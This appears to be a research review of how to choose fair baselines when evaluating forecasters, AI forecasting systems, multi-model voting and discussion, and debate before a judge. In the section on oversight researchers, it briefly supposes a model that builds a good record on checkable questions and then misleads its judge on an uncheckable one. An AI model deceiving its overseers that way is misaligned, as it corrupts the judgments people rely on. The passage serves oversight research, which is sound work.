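Even a fair victory over the analysts' market might be weak evidence about experts. In a comment on Arb's review, Christian Ruhl noted that intelligence analysts tend to specialise but could forecast anything they liked in the market. For example, a specialist on the Horn of Africa might have forecast the price of the rouble. Some analysts may have kept to their own subjects, while others may have treated the market as a game or a break from work.

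The prediction market seemed more accurate than analysts' written reports. Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports and a prediction market*, took 99 forecasts from 41 intelligence reports and posted the same questions on the market. The market's probabilities were on average 0.114 closer to the outcomes, on a scale from 0 to 1. By this measure, the reports would have been an easier baseline for the volunteers to beat than the market.

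But the reports expressed their forecasts in words, so Stastny and Lehner asked five experienced analysts to read them and supply probabilities. In the commentary *Too soon to tell*, Mandel (2019) argued that this made the comparison inconclusive. The five readers' average Brier scores ranged from 0.145 to 0.362, and readers whose own forecasts were more accurate also inferred more accurate probabilities from the reports, with a correlation of 0.98. The baseline may therefore have measured the readers' judgment as much as the report writers' judgment.

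A better test would give experts and skilled forecasters the same questions and combine both groups' answers in the same way. Arb's review found only one study that compared two such crowds, an unpublished extension of work by Sell and colleagues. In that study, the forecasters' advantage was about 3%.

### What oversight researchers can use

Oversight experiments can easily repeat the mistake of comparing the project with ACE's control group. Suppose a team trains its judges, shows them a debate and takes a majority vote of three verdicts. If the baseline is one untrained judge working alone, any gain could come from the training, the debate or the vote. The team can separate these effects by randomly assigning judges to work with or without training and with or without a debate, then scoring both single verdicts and votes of three in each group.

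Testing every combination is better than adding one ingredient after another, because the order can affect how much credit each receives. The fourth-season team polls show this:

| Starting from | Change | Improvement in Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary forecasters, simple average | Use the full algorithm | 0.025 |
| Superforecasters, simple average | Use the full algorithm | 0.010 |
| Ordinary forecasters, simple average | Use superforecasters | 0.062 |
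| Ordinary forecasters, full algorithm | Use superforecasters | 0.047 |

The algorithm helped more than twice as much with ordinary forecasters as with superforecasters. Testing it on only one group would have been misleading about its value for the other. Similarly, a debate protocol might help novice judges a lot and experts very little.

Researchers should also aggregate both sides of a comparison in the same way. If they combine five verdicts after a debate, they should combine five verdicts from unaided judges as well. They should keep every individual judgment so that a later critic can apply the same rule to both sides, as Atanasov and colleagues did with the superforecaster market. A critic can't do this for the analysts in Goldstein's study, because their market produced prices instead of stated probabilities.

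The sizes of the effects are less likely to carry over. ACE questions stayed open for months, so discarding old forecasts helped, but a judge who gives one verdict on one answer has no old forecasts to discard. Weighting people by past accuracy requires questions with known outcomes, and ACE produced more of these every season. Overseers may have to judge work that nobody can check even afterwards. They could measure judges' accuracy on easier questions, but it might not predict accuracy on the hard ones. Selecting the best judges also helps less when they are all copies of the same model, because they differ much less in skill than thousands of volunteers do.

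ACE forecasters had little reason to mislead the people combining their forecasts, because accuracy earned them a place on the leaderboard. But a model under oversight may gain from misleading its judge. It could build a good record on questions the judge can check, then give a false answer to one the judge can't. Weights based on past accuracy would then give the most influence to the model just as it gives the false answer.

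## Which comparisons AI forecasters and AI-assisted forecasters have passed

By late 2026, the best AI forecasting systems predicted events better than the general public and about as well as elite human forecasters, but most AI systems still lost to prediction-market prices. A single system can win, draw and lose in this way. *AIA Forecaster* reports these Brier scores for its 2025 system:

| Questions | AI system | Public median | Superforecaster median | Market price |
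|---|---|---|---|---|
| 498 from the ForecastBench test | 0.108 | 0.145 | 0.111 | |
| The 76 of these that came from prediction markets | 0.075 | 0.104 | 0.074 | 0.097 |
| 1,610 forecasts on heavily traded markets | 0.126 | | | 0.111 |

For each question, the public median is the middle forecast from about 49 people, and the superforecaster median is the middle forecast from about eight. The system's small differences from the superforecasters are not statistically significant.

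The system beat the market price on the 76 questions but not on the heavily traded markets (at least 5,000 contracts traded). Researchers who claim to have beaten the market should therefore report its trading volume.

### ForecastBench and the Metaculus tournaments

ForecastBench collects forecasts of events that have not happened yet. Half its questions come from forecasting platforms and prediction markets, and software generates the other half from data series such as share prices.

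The public median was the first human baseline that AI forecasters passed. It once ranked second on ForecastBench, behind the superforecasters, but was 22nd by October 2025, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*, a synthesis of Metaculus's analyses. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecaster median. The best system, from Cassi AI, had a *p*-value of 0.41 in a test of whether it differed from the superforecasters. Systems from xAI and Google DeepMind had *p*-values between 0.14 and 0.16.

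The superforecasters made their forecasts in July 2024, so they and the newer AI systems answered different questions. ForecastBench adjusts for difficulty on market questions by subtracting the market price's Brier score from each forecaster's. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) calculates that the superforecasters beat the price by 0.017 on 57 questions, and that Cassi's system beat it by 0.022 on its own questions. Comparing these two figures assumes that the market was equally hard to beat on both sets of questions.

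Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the 39 superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas they normally discuss questions and revise their answers. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, but its point is sound. The result concerns the median of separate 2024 forecasts, not what a superforecaster team could do today. The Institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

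The forecasting platform Metaculus makes a more even comparison. Its tournaments compare a team of ten professional forecasters ("Pros") with a team of ten AI "bots" on the same questions. For yes/no questions, each team's forecast is the median of its members' forecasts. Metaculus hides the Pros' forecasts from the bots. It picks the ten bots by their scores on questions the Pros do not answer, which avoids choosing the best bots in hindsight.

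On Metaculus's scale, where 0 means the bot and Pro teams did equally well, the bots scored between −8.9 and −20.0 in four tournaments from mid-2024 to mid-2025. In spring 2026 they scored −1.25 on 99 questions, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 1 December 2026) reports that they scored −0.26 in the summer, and that the Pros' lead was far from statistically significant (*p* = 0.935).

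The choice of bots changed the score by much more than that lead. The median of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the same Pros. As with the small crowds of economists, pooling a few good forecasters worked better than pooling everyone.

Pooling can also bias a comparison if only one side does it. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* complained that ForecastBench compared single models with a crowd's median. This is less of a problem for Cassi's system, which combines several models. Rankings of individuals on Metaculus can instead favor the bots, because many bots average several runs while each person enters one forecast. Even so, four of the ten Pros beat every bot in summer 2026, down from nine in the spring.

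*The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) says that AI forecasters "now equal or beat top human performance" on traditional questions. There is better evidence that they equal top humans than that they beat them. Bots held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup, an open contest, when *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) described it in August, but places in such a contest depend partly on luck.

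### Why a tie can be weak evidence of equality

A small test can miss a large difference in accuracy between forecasters. *Wisdom of the silicon crowd* (Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues, 2024) combined forecasts from 12 language models on 31 yes/no questions and compared them with the forecasts of 925 people in a three-month tournament. The researchers did not add a news-retrieval system. The combined forecasts beat a no-information benchmark, and their accuracy did not differ significantly from the human crowd's.

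If the difference between two crowds' Brier scores has a standard deviation of 0.2 across questions, the average difference over 31 questions has a standard error of 0.2/√31, or 0.036. If the true gap were 0.034, the same as the gap between the public and the superforecasters on the 498 ForecastBench questions, the observed difference would be statistically significant only about one time in six. Reaching significance 80% of the time would take about 270 questions.

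To argue that two methods are equally good, researchers should decide beforehand the largest difference that would not matter, then show that the whole confidence interval for the difference lies within that margin. The spring Metaculus result would pass this test with a margin of 5 points but not with a margin of 2.

A later study, *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026), compared models with prices on the prediction market Manifold on 208 questions. It took each price from the date when the model's training data ended, so that traders wouldn't benefit from later news. The models' average forecast still had twice the market's Brier score, a large gap in the market's favor. This doesn't contradict the silicon crowd study, which used different questions and a different human baseline and could easily have missed a real gap.

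### Averaging two forecasts instead of showing one to the other forecaster

In a second experiment, Schoenegger and colleagues showed models the human crowd's median forecast and let them revise their own. The revised forecasts were more accurate than the models' first ones, but less accurate than an average of the human and model forecasts. A comparison with only the first forecasts would have hidden that the models had not used some of the information in the two forecasts.

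The same baseline suits trials in which people see an AI's forecasts. In *AI-Augmented Predictions* (2024), 991 people answered six forecasting questions and could consult an assistant built on what was then a frontier model. One version gave advice modelled on superforecasters' methods, while the other was designed to be overconfident and neglect base rates. People with either version were 24% to 28% more accurate than a control group.

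The control group also had an AI model, but a less advanced one that gave no numerical predictions. The gain could come from a better model, from seeing a number, or from discussing the forecast. The good advice mattered little, since the bad assistant helped almost as much. When the researchers left out one unusual question, the good assistant's gain rose to 41% and the bad one's to 29%. With only six questions, one question can change the result a lot, however many people take part.

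The headline gain is assisted people's improvement over other people, not over the assistant's own forecasts, so it cannot show that the people added anything. Researchers can check whether they did by also scoring the assistant alone and the average of its forecast and each person's forecast from before the conversation.

### When the AI can see the market price

For market questions, ForecastBench includes the market's price in the prompt. A system can therefore score well by repeating that price, so the price is the baseline to beat. Good Judgment points out that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompts.

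*AIA Forecaster* separates the effects of search and the price on the 76 ForecastBench questions from prediction markets:

| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Model with neither search nor price | 0.116 |
| Model with the price only | 0.103 |
| The price itself | 0.096 |
| Model with search only | 0.085 |
| Model with search and the price | 0.075 |

The model without search improved its score by 0.013 when it saw the price, but it would have improved by 0.020 if it had just repeated the price. The model with search did better than the price even without seeing it, which is much stronger evidence of forecasting skill.

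Dominus found the same pattern on the live benchmark. Its index gives 50 to a forecaster who always says 50% and 100 to a perfect forecaster. ForecastBench's own test models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Copying the price would have scored 70.9.

Of 527 entries with enough settled market questions, 442 were significantly less accurate than the market, and none was significantly more accurate after Dominus corrected for the number of tests. The entries were compared with the market price on the day forecasts were due, but their prompts contained a price from ten days earlier, so Dominus is not quite right to say that they lost to the price they were shown. The newer price was more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.077 against 0.084 for the older one, so the test was harder than that description suggests. Still, 204 of the 273 entries on the leaderboard did no better than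 they would have by copying the older price.

Before the correction, Cassi's system did beat the newer price (*p* = 0.004). Dominus considers this test fair because the Forecasting Research Institute had singled out the system beforehand. But the Institute chose the system for its high rank on the same leaderboard, and it may have ranked high partly by luck, which would inflate its lead.

Matching the market is also less impressive if the AI consulted the market's forecasts. Good Judgment describes a *Financial Times* test in which an AI system matched the market on US interest-rate decisions. According to its explanation of one forecast, the system had relied heavily on market-based trackers.

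### Beating the price and adding to it

An AI forecast can be less accurate than the market price and still improve it, if it reflects information that traders have missed. Researchers can test this by blending the two forecasts and checking whether the blend is more accurate than the price alone.

Let *m* be the market price, *f* the AI forecast and *y* the outcome, which is 1 or 0. A blend that gives the AI a weight of *w* is *m* + *w*(*f* − *m*), and its Brier score is

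mean of (*y* − *m*)² − 2*w* × mean of (*y* − *m*)(*f* − *m*) + *w*² × mean of (*f* − *m*)².

The first term is the price's own score. The second reduces the error if, when the AI disagrees with the price, the outcome tends to lie on the AI's side. The third is the penalty for moving away from the price. The weight that gives the lowest score is

*w* = mean of (*y* − *m*)(*f* − *m*) / mean of (*f* − *m*)².

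If this weight is above 0, some blend of the AI forecast and the price beats the price. The AI forecast beats the price on its own only if the weight is above one half. Beating the price is therefore a stronger claim than adding information to it.

*AIA Forecaster* compares the market price with both the AI system alone and a blend of the two. On the heavily traded markets, the system scored worse than the price (0.126 against 0.111, where lower is better), but a blend scored 0.106, better than either. The best weight on the AI was 0.33, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.12 to 0.47. The researchers scored each blend on forecasts they hadn't used to fit the weight. However, the 1,610 forecasts cover only 322 questions, each at five dates, so they provide less evidence than 1,610 separate questions would.

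On the 76 ForecastBench questions, the best weight on the AI in a blend of its forecast and the market price was 0.87. The blend scored 0.079, slightly worse than the AI alone, so the price added little to the AI's forecast.

A newer test found no benefit from blending. Tao, Li and Fan (2026), in *ForecastGym*, gave four models the same search results on prediction-market questions that opened in September 2026. These are the scores for the last forecast on each of 144 settled questions:

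| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Average of the four models | 0.219 |
| Half models, half price | 0.189 |
| One-fifth models, four-fifths price | 0.179 |
| Price alone | 0.176 |

With these scores, the formula gives a best weight slightly below 0, so no blend would have beaten the price on these questions. Tao and colleagues took the one-fifth weight from earlier research rather than fitting it to the test questions.

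They also showed one model the price. This cut its Brier score by 0.018 over all its forecasts, but the model still scored 0.010 worse than the price. A plain average of the price and the four models' mean forecast scored 0.006 worse than the price. That average drew on more models, but they again found no sign that letting a model interpret the price worked better than arithmetic.

The two studies may disagree because their AI systems differed. The AIA system chose its own searches and combined ten runs, while the models in *ForecastGym* had to use results from one search provider. The kind of market may matter too. *Forecasting Future Language* (2026) found that blending helped in markets about which words companies would mention in earnings calls. *TimeSeek* (2026) found that models performed best relative to the market when its price was near 50%, which suggests giving the AI more weight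 there, though the paper does not present this as a tested rule.

A blend can also beat the price even when the added forecast contains no new information. If events priced at 80% happen 85% of the time, blending the price with any more confident forecast may help. A recalibrated price is then the fairer baseline, and *When Do Language Models Add Value?* used recalibrated prices for its external probabilities.

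### Answers that leak into the test

Many AI forecasting tests use events that have already happened, because waiting for new ones takes months. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, warn that such tests can leak the answers to the model. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) distinguishes leakage through the material a model receives from leakage through its weights, which cleaning the test data cannot remove.

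*Reading or Remembering?* (2026) gives an example of leakage through the weights. Researchers may ask a model to read a 2021 statement from the US central bank and predict inflation. If the model's training data included commentary from 2022, it can remember that inflation rose instead of inferring it from the statement. One check is to give the model only the date and ask about the outcome, because if it answers well, it did not need the statement.

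Search engines leak answers even when researchers ask only for older pages, because websites update pages without changing their dates. The AIA researchers requested information about a company's shares as of July 2024 and received a July 2025 price from a live display on an old page.

Tao and colleagues measured the effect of leaked outcomes by saving search results while questions were open and repeating the searches after the outcomes were known. With one provider's date filter on, the later results all but stated the outcome for 92% of questions. A model using these later results had a Brier score of 0.080, compared with 0.224 when it used results from before the outcome.

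Leakage can also make one model look better than another. In the AIA tests, the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b appeared to beat the other models and the market with a score of 0.108. The researchers then found that 17% of its news searches had returned leaked information, which affected 57% of the questions. Each forecast draws on many searches, so even a low leakage rate per search can contaminate a large share of a test's questions.

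For the main AIA system, the researchers estimated that 1.65% of search results leaked information about the outcome. On ForecastBench, replacing every heavily flagged forecast with 50% changed the score only from 0.1159 to 0.1166. They did not report the same check for the blend with heavily traded markets. Leaks would be especially misleading there, because an AI that has seen the outcome disagrees with the price in the right direction, as it would if it had found something that traders missed.

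According to the formula for the best weight, answers would have had to leak for roughly 13% of forecasts to give the system a weight of 0.33, if its disagreements with the price were otherwise worthless. That seems high for a system with few leaks per search, but it is possible. In a live test, where leakage could not occur, the system scored 0.100 and the market 0.111, but only 64 questions had closed, too few to show which was more accurate.

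Leakage gives the AI an advantage over the market, so it cannot explain why the models in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* lost. It also cannot affect the main ForecastBench and Metaculus results, because forecasters submit their answers before anyone knows the outcomes.

Paleka and colleagues also warn that test scores may not carry over to real forecasting, and this applies even to live tests. More than half of the forecasts in *ForecastGym* were standard sports bets, on which the models came within 0.004 of the market's Brier score. Almost all of their shortfall came from other subjects, such as album sales, review scores and awards, so a test with only sports questions would have shown the same models almost level with the market.

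## Comparing ensembles and discussions among models at equal cost

When three models answer a question, read one another's answers and answer again, the discussion takes six calls (separate requests to a model). Comparing the group's final answer with a single answer from one model confuses the effect of exchanging arguments with the effect of producing several answers. A majority vote over several answers often beats one answer, even without discussion. When all the answers come from one model, researchers call the vote **self-consistency**.

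### One answer, a vote and a discussion

Researchers can separate the effect of pooling answers from the effect of discussion by scoring the models' single first answers, a majority vote over those answers, and a majority vote after discussion. The gain from pooling is how much the first vote improves on a single answer. Any further gain in the second vote comes from the discussion.

Choi and colleagues ran this comparison with five copies of a model on seven benchmarks, which included arithmetic, medicine, formal logic and common sense. They tried nine forms of discussion, which differed in length and in who could read whose answers. These are the average scores for two small open-weight models, with the best form of discussion for each:

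| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 72.0% | 62.0% |
| Vote over five first answers | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Best discussion | 73.8% | 69.9% |

Discussion scored 3.1 and 2.5 points lower than the vote, even though it used 15 calls and the vote used five. It gained 1.7 and 7.9 points over a single answer, so it could look like a success if that were the only baseline.

For Qwen, arithmetic accounts for the whole difference. The vote got 99% of the arithmetic questions right and the discussion 76%. Without arithmetic, the two methods average 73.2% and 73.4%. For Llama, the vote still scores about 2 points higher. The results therefore better support the claim that discussion added nothing on average than the claim that it did harm.

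With a larger Qwen model, the choice of baseline mattered even more. On school mathematics problems, a single answer scored 75.7%, a vote 94.3%, and the best discussion 94.0%. Leaving out the vote would make discussion appear to add 18 points.

### Why discussion may leave accuracy unchanged

Choi and colleagues also offer a theoretical explanation. In their model, each participant keeps a weight for every possible answer. Its belief in an answer is that answer's share of the total weight, which is also its chance of giving that answer. In each round:

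1. Every participant draws an answer at random according to its weights.
2. Each participant reads *m* of these answers, including its own.
3. For each answer it reads, it adds 1 to that answer's weight.

Suppose a participant has total weight *A* and belief *p* in the right answer. If *c* of the answers it reads are right, its new belief is

(*Ap* + *c*) / (*A* + *m*).

The expected value of *c* is *m* times the average belief of the participants it reads. If that average equals *p*, the expected new belief is

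(*Ap* + *mp*) / (*A* + *m*) = *p*.

For example, a participant with a total weight of 10 and a belief of 60% reads five answers. On average, three are right, which leaves its belief at 9/15, or 60%. If all five are right, its belief rises to 73%, and if only one is right, it falls to 47%. These changes cancel out on average, so the belief is what mathematicians call a **martingale**.

The theorem is about each participant's belief, so discussion can still change how often the vote is right. If five such participants choose between two answers, a vote over their first answers is right 68.3% of the time, and a vote after one round in which everyone reads all the answers is right 67.5% of the time. Accuracy falls because reading the same answers moves their beliefs together, which makes them more likely to be wrong at the same time.

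The average accuracy of the five copies stayed nearly flat over successive rounds in the experiments, as the theory predicts. But several of its assumptions can fail:

- **Every answer counts equally.** A sound argument may persuade more than a flawed one, as when people solve a puzzle whose solution is easy to check. Discussion would then raise accuracy.
- **The others are as reliable as the reader.** A weak model can expect to improve by reading stronger ones, while a strong model can expect to get worse by reading weaker ones.
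- **Participants update in proportion to what they read.** A model that always switches to the most common answer will raise its own accuracy if the majority is usually right, but the group still does no better than the vote.

Choi and colleagues tested ways to favor right answers in discussions among models. In one version, a model that had given the right answer kept it in all later rounds. After five rounds, this raised Qwen's score on formal logic from 50% to 68%, but it requires knowing the right answer. In two versions that don't require this, the models sometimes or always kept to the majority's answer. Both beat ordinary discussion, but neither beat the plain vote on average.

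### Comparisons with stronger single-model methods

Researchers began to doubt discussion soon after it was introduced. *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues, 2026) describes a test by Huang and colleagues, first posted in 2023, in which discussion did no better than self-consistency on school mathematics problems when both used the same number of answers. In 2024, Smit and colleagues found, mainly on medical questions, that discussion did not reliably beat other ways of combining answers.

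Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *If Multi-Agent Debate is the Answer, What is the Question?*, ran a broader test of five discussion methods on nine benchmarks with four models. They set each method to use about six calls. One baseline was a single call with **chain-of-thought** prompting, which asks a model to think step by step before it answers. Each discussion method was significantly better than this baseline in at most 20% of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark.

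The scores of GPT-4o-mini on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, show how the baseline affects the result:

| Method | Accuracy | Gain from discussion, in points |
|---|---|---|
| One answer, plain prompt | 65.3% | +9.4 |
| One answer, step by step | 80.7% | −6.0 |
| Vote over step-by-step answers | 82.1% | −7.4 |
| Discussion | 74.7% | |

With this model, discussion methods beat the plain prompt in 34 of 45 comparisons. The earlier successes were therefore real, but they came from comparison with a weak baseline. Discussion methods did sometimes beat stronger baselines. On a set of competition mathematics problems, two of them scored 75.4% and 75.9%, compared with 74.0% for the vote. On one programming benchmark, a discussion method scored 85.6%, compared with 78.1% for a single step-by-step answer.

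Zhang and colleagues used each discussion method's original prompts in this test, and one sentence about thinking step by step made a 15-point difference on MMLU. Some of the discussion methods' losses may therefore come from their prompts. The comparison by Choi and colleagues avoids this problem because the vote and the discussion start from the same answers.

A gain may also come from the models taking a second look at the question. *The Cost of Consensus* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) tested this by having ten copies of a small model revise their answers without seeing each other's. Another control inserted reasoning about unrelated problems to test whether extra text alone changes the result. Discussion was no more accurate than revising alone, and it used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many **tokens** (the word fragments that models read and write). The models often adopted the most common answer,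 even after reading only two other answers. The study covers only models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and two of its three models answered just 100 questions per benchmark.

### Where discussions and mixtures won at equal budget

Wunderlich and colleagues reached a more favorable conclusion in a paper at a 2026 workshop of the Association for Computational Linguistics. They gave every method the same step-by-step instruction and estimated each method's computing time. One method was a **mixture of agents**, in which a model reads several proposed answers and combines them into a new one, sometimes over several layers. In this study, a single model generated all the proposals.

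The experiment used Llama 3.1 70B and 1,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. A single answer per question scored 64.3%. With up to about 20 times as much computation, the best results were 68.7% for voting, 70.0% for discussion and 71.4% for the mixture. This is evidence that reading and combining answers can improve accuracy more than counting them does.

The leads of 1.3 and 2.7 points are uncertain, since each score has a margin of error of about 3 points. The researchers also used the test questions to pick the best settings. Voting has only one setting, the number of samples, whereas discussion and mixtures have two, which gives them more chances to score well by luck. But mixtures did well at many settings, which is less likely to be luck.

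Zhang and colleagues also used MMLU-Pro, where the vote scored 66.3% and an ordinary discussion 62.8%. The type of question therefore can't explain why the two studies disagree. They used different models, prompts and budgets, any of which could be responsible. Wunderlich and colleagues themselves recommend voting when the budget is no more than three times the cost of one answer. They also found that extra computation raised accuracy by 9.0 points on hard questions but only 2.2 on easy ones, so a test with easy questions is unlikely to show a large advantage for any method.

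The same budget could also be used to run a larger model. No method raised the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama above 53% at any amount of computation tested, well below what the 70-billion-parameter version scored with a single answer. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) describes the decision about how to use the budget as a choice between scaling up one agent and scaling out to many.

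### Giving one model the whole budget

Newer models can also spend a budget on longer reasoning before they answer. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, made this the baseline. They set the same cap on reasoning tokens for one model and for five kinds of group, which had to divide the allowance among their members. The questions required several facts to be linked together. Averaged over four models and two benchmarks, the results were:

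| Cap on reasoning tokens | One model | Discussion |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 37.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 38.8% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 42.0% |

A cap of 100 tokens allows almost no useful reasoning. At higher caps, the single model was the best system or statistically indistinguishable from the best, though its lead was small when the cap was high. But with Gemini 2.5 Pro on the harder benchmark, discussion scored 3 to 5 points higher than the single model at every cap from 500 tokens up. Asking the single model to analyse the question before answering narrowed this gap.

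Tran and Kiela give a theoretical reason to expect the single model to do well. Agents write their messages from the original question and context. A predictor with the full context could write the same messages and apply the same rule for turning them into an answer, so the best possible predictor with the full context is at least as accurate as one with only the messages.

However, real models do not make perfect use of what they read. When the researchers replaced 70% of the context with random tokens, a group that worked through the question in steps did better than the single model. Splitting up the work may therefore help when relevant information is hard to find.

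Actual token use differed even though the caps were equal. On questions that both got right, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote an average of 217 reasoning tokens alone and 483 in the step-by-step group. The single model therefore used fewer tokens than the matched caps suggest, and its accuracy might have been higher if it had used its full allowance.

Equal budgets are harder to arrange for agents that carry out tasks. In *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, Yang and Shi (2026) compared one customer-service agent with a team of a planner, a database agent and a policy adviser. They tested a rule from *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) that teams help when a single agent succeeds on fewer than about 45% of tasks. In the two settings clearly below that level, the team scored 13 and 22 points lower than the single agent. With no budget limit, the team at best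 matched the single agent, while using 5.5 times its typical number of tokens.

That team was at a disadvantage because its planner could not see the descriptions of the database tools. When the planner ordered changes to records, the database agent carried out only about a quarter of the orders exactly as written. The result is strong evidence against this design but weaker evidence against teams in general.

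### What counts as an equal budget

Two methods can cost the same by one measure and very different amounts by another. Suppose a question has 100 tokens and each answer has 300. One method takes a vote over 15 answers. In the other, five models answer, then read all five answers and revise their own, twice. If reading a token costs a fifth as much as writing one, the budgets are:

| Measure | Vote | Discussion |
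|---|---|---|
| Calls | 15 | 15 |
| Tokens written | 4,500 | 4,500 |
| Tokens read | 1,500 | 16,500 |
| Cost, in written tokens | 4,800 | 7,800 |
| Steps that must happen in order | 1 | 3 |

The two methods use the same number of calls and output tokens, but the discussion costs 63% more money. For the same price, the vote could have used 24 answers. The vote is also faster, since all its calls can run at once.

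The right measure depends on the claim. Yang and Shi counted only written tokens because their single agent read 57 tokens for each one it wrote in a pilot run, so counting both would mostly have penalised the team for reading the same instructions several times. Counting only written tokens makes sense for a claim about reasoning, but a claim about value for money should use the actual bill. According to Yang and Shi, Jwalapuram and colleagues found in 2026 that automatically designed teams cost up to ten times as much by that measure as a vote over five samples, and mostly did worse.

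Researchers can report accuracy at several budgets and list the model calls, tokens, money and time used at each. Readers can then see whether a method's lead depends on how the budget is measured or disappears as the budget grows.

### Why shared errors limit what a vote can gain

Correlated errors limit a majority vote much as they limit a simple average. Researchers can express the loss as an **effective number of votes**, the number of independent judges whose average would have as little random error. For *n* judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ, it is

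*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ).

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this for nine models from seven model families. The models had to say whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and the right answer was the majority view of 100 people. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the nine models were worth

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

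independent votes. The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time. If the models had made independent errors, it would have been right about 94% of the time. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong on 9.1% of questions.

The panel beat its typical member, which scored 67.5%, but the best single model scored 71.8%, about the same as the panel. On two other datasets, the best single model beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. Kohli used the test questions themselves to pick the best model, which favors that model, but with 1,000 questions luck is unlikely to explain a lead of 6.5 points. The best model varied by dataset, so researchers need to choose it using questions of the same kind.

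*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found the same problem with 15 models. Their majority vote scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but voting could not identify which one. Models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

Using better models may not solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined over 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. A judge model may therefore approve a wrong answer because it would have made the same mistake. In the study, judge models overestimated the accuracy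 of weaker models for this reason.

Error overlap varies widely, so measuring it can help researchers choose models. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer to difficult science questions when at least one was wrong. The rate ranged from 2% to 47% across four example pairs.

A panel with a low effective number of votes can still be useful. In *SynthAVE* (2026), 21 judges, made by combining several models with different prompts, were equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes, yet the panel beat every individual judge. Errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families, so adding a new family helped more than adding a new prompt. In Kohli's panel, the model family made little difference.

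### Mixing models or repeating the best one

An evaluation of a group of different models should also compare the group with its best single model, both answering once and sampled as many times as the group makes calls. Without these baselines, a gain that comes only from including one strong model or taking more samples can be mistaken for a benefit of diversity.

*Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities* (2024), the original paper on mixtures, found that proposals from different models worked better than repeated proposals from one. *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison using the strongest of the six models for the single-model proposals. On a benchmark that measures how often a judge model prefers a system's replies to reference answers, one reply from that model scored 53.1%. Combining one reply from each of the six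 models scored 59.1%, and combining six replies from the strongest model scored 65.7%, with a separate model doing the combining in both cases. The mixture therefore beat a single reply from the strongest model by 6.0 points but scored 6.6 points below the baseline that used the same number of replies.

Li and colleagues suspect that the original study got the opposite result because it sampled a weaker model repeatedly. They found that performance depended on both the quality and the diversity of the proposals, but more on quality. When a weaker model was added, its lower quality often hurt performance more than the added diversity helped.

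They also tested 13 mixtures of three specialised models. On questions about code, the best mixture scored 47.0%, while one answer from the coding specialist scored 49.5%. On mathematics, the best mixture scored 67.6%, while the mathematics specialist alone scored 69.6%. Mixing helped more on a test that combined tasks suited to different specialists. Two mixtures beat repeated sampling there, but only by 0.17 and 0.35 points.

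Other studies found larger gains from mixing models. Zhang and colleagues had each participant in a discussion use a randomly chosen model, which improved all the discussion methods they tested. *Mixture-of-Models* (2026) reran its protocol with copies of the group's best model. The copies did not match the mixed group, so the paper attributes its gain to the mix.

A mix of complementary models can outperform repeated samples from the best single model. *Mixture of Complementary Agents for Robust LLM Ensemble* (2026) chose which models to combine and how many proposals to take from each. In one test, the chosen mix scored 49.8%, compared with 38.0% when every proposal came from the best model. In another, the mix scored 81.2%, compared with 78.6%, even though it left out the best individual model.

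## Comparing debate before a judge with other uses of the same models

The strong model and weaker judge in a debate could also work together in simpler ways, or the strong model could answer alone. Judged debate therefore has at least six possible baselines, each of which tests a different part of it:

| Baseline | What the judge works from | What debate adds |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided judge | The question alone | Everything the debaters contribute |
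| Judge with the source text | The question and the full text | Nothing, because this is a ceiling |
| Assigned consultancy | A case for one answer, which is wrong half the time | A case for the other answer, and replies |
| Double consultancy | Separate cases for both answers | Replies |
| Open consultancy | A case for the answer the strong model chose | An opponent |
| Debater's own answer | There is no judge | The arguments and the judge |

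### When only the debaters can read the text

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested debate on questions about science-fiction stories. Only the debaters could read the story, so their advantage over the judge was information, not greater ability. Each question had one right answer and one tempting wrong answer. Debaters could quote the story, and software marked which quotes were genuine.

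| Method | Model judge | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 48% | 60% |
| Assigned consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |

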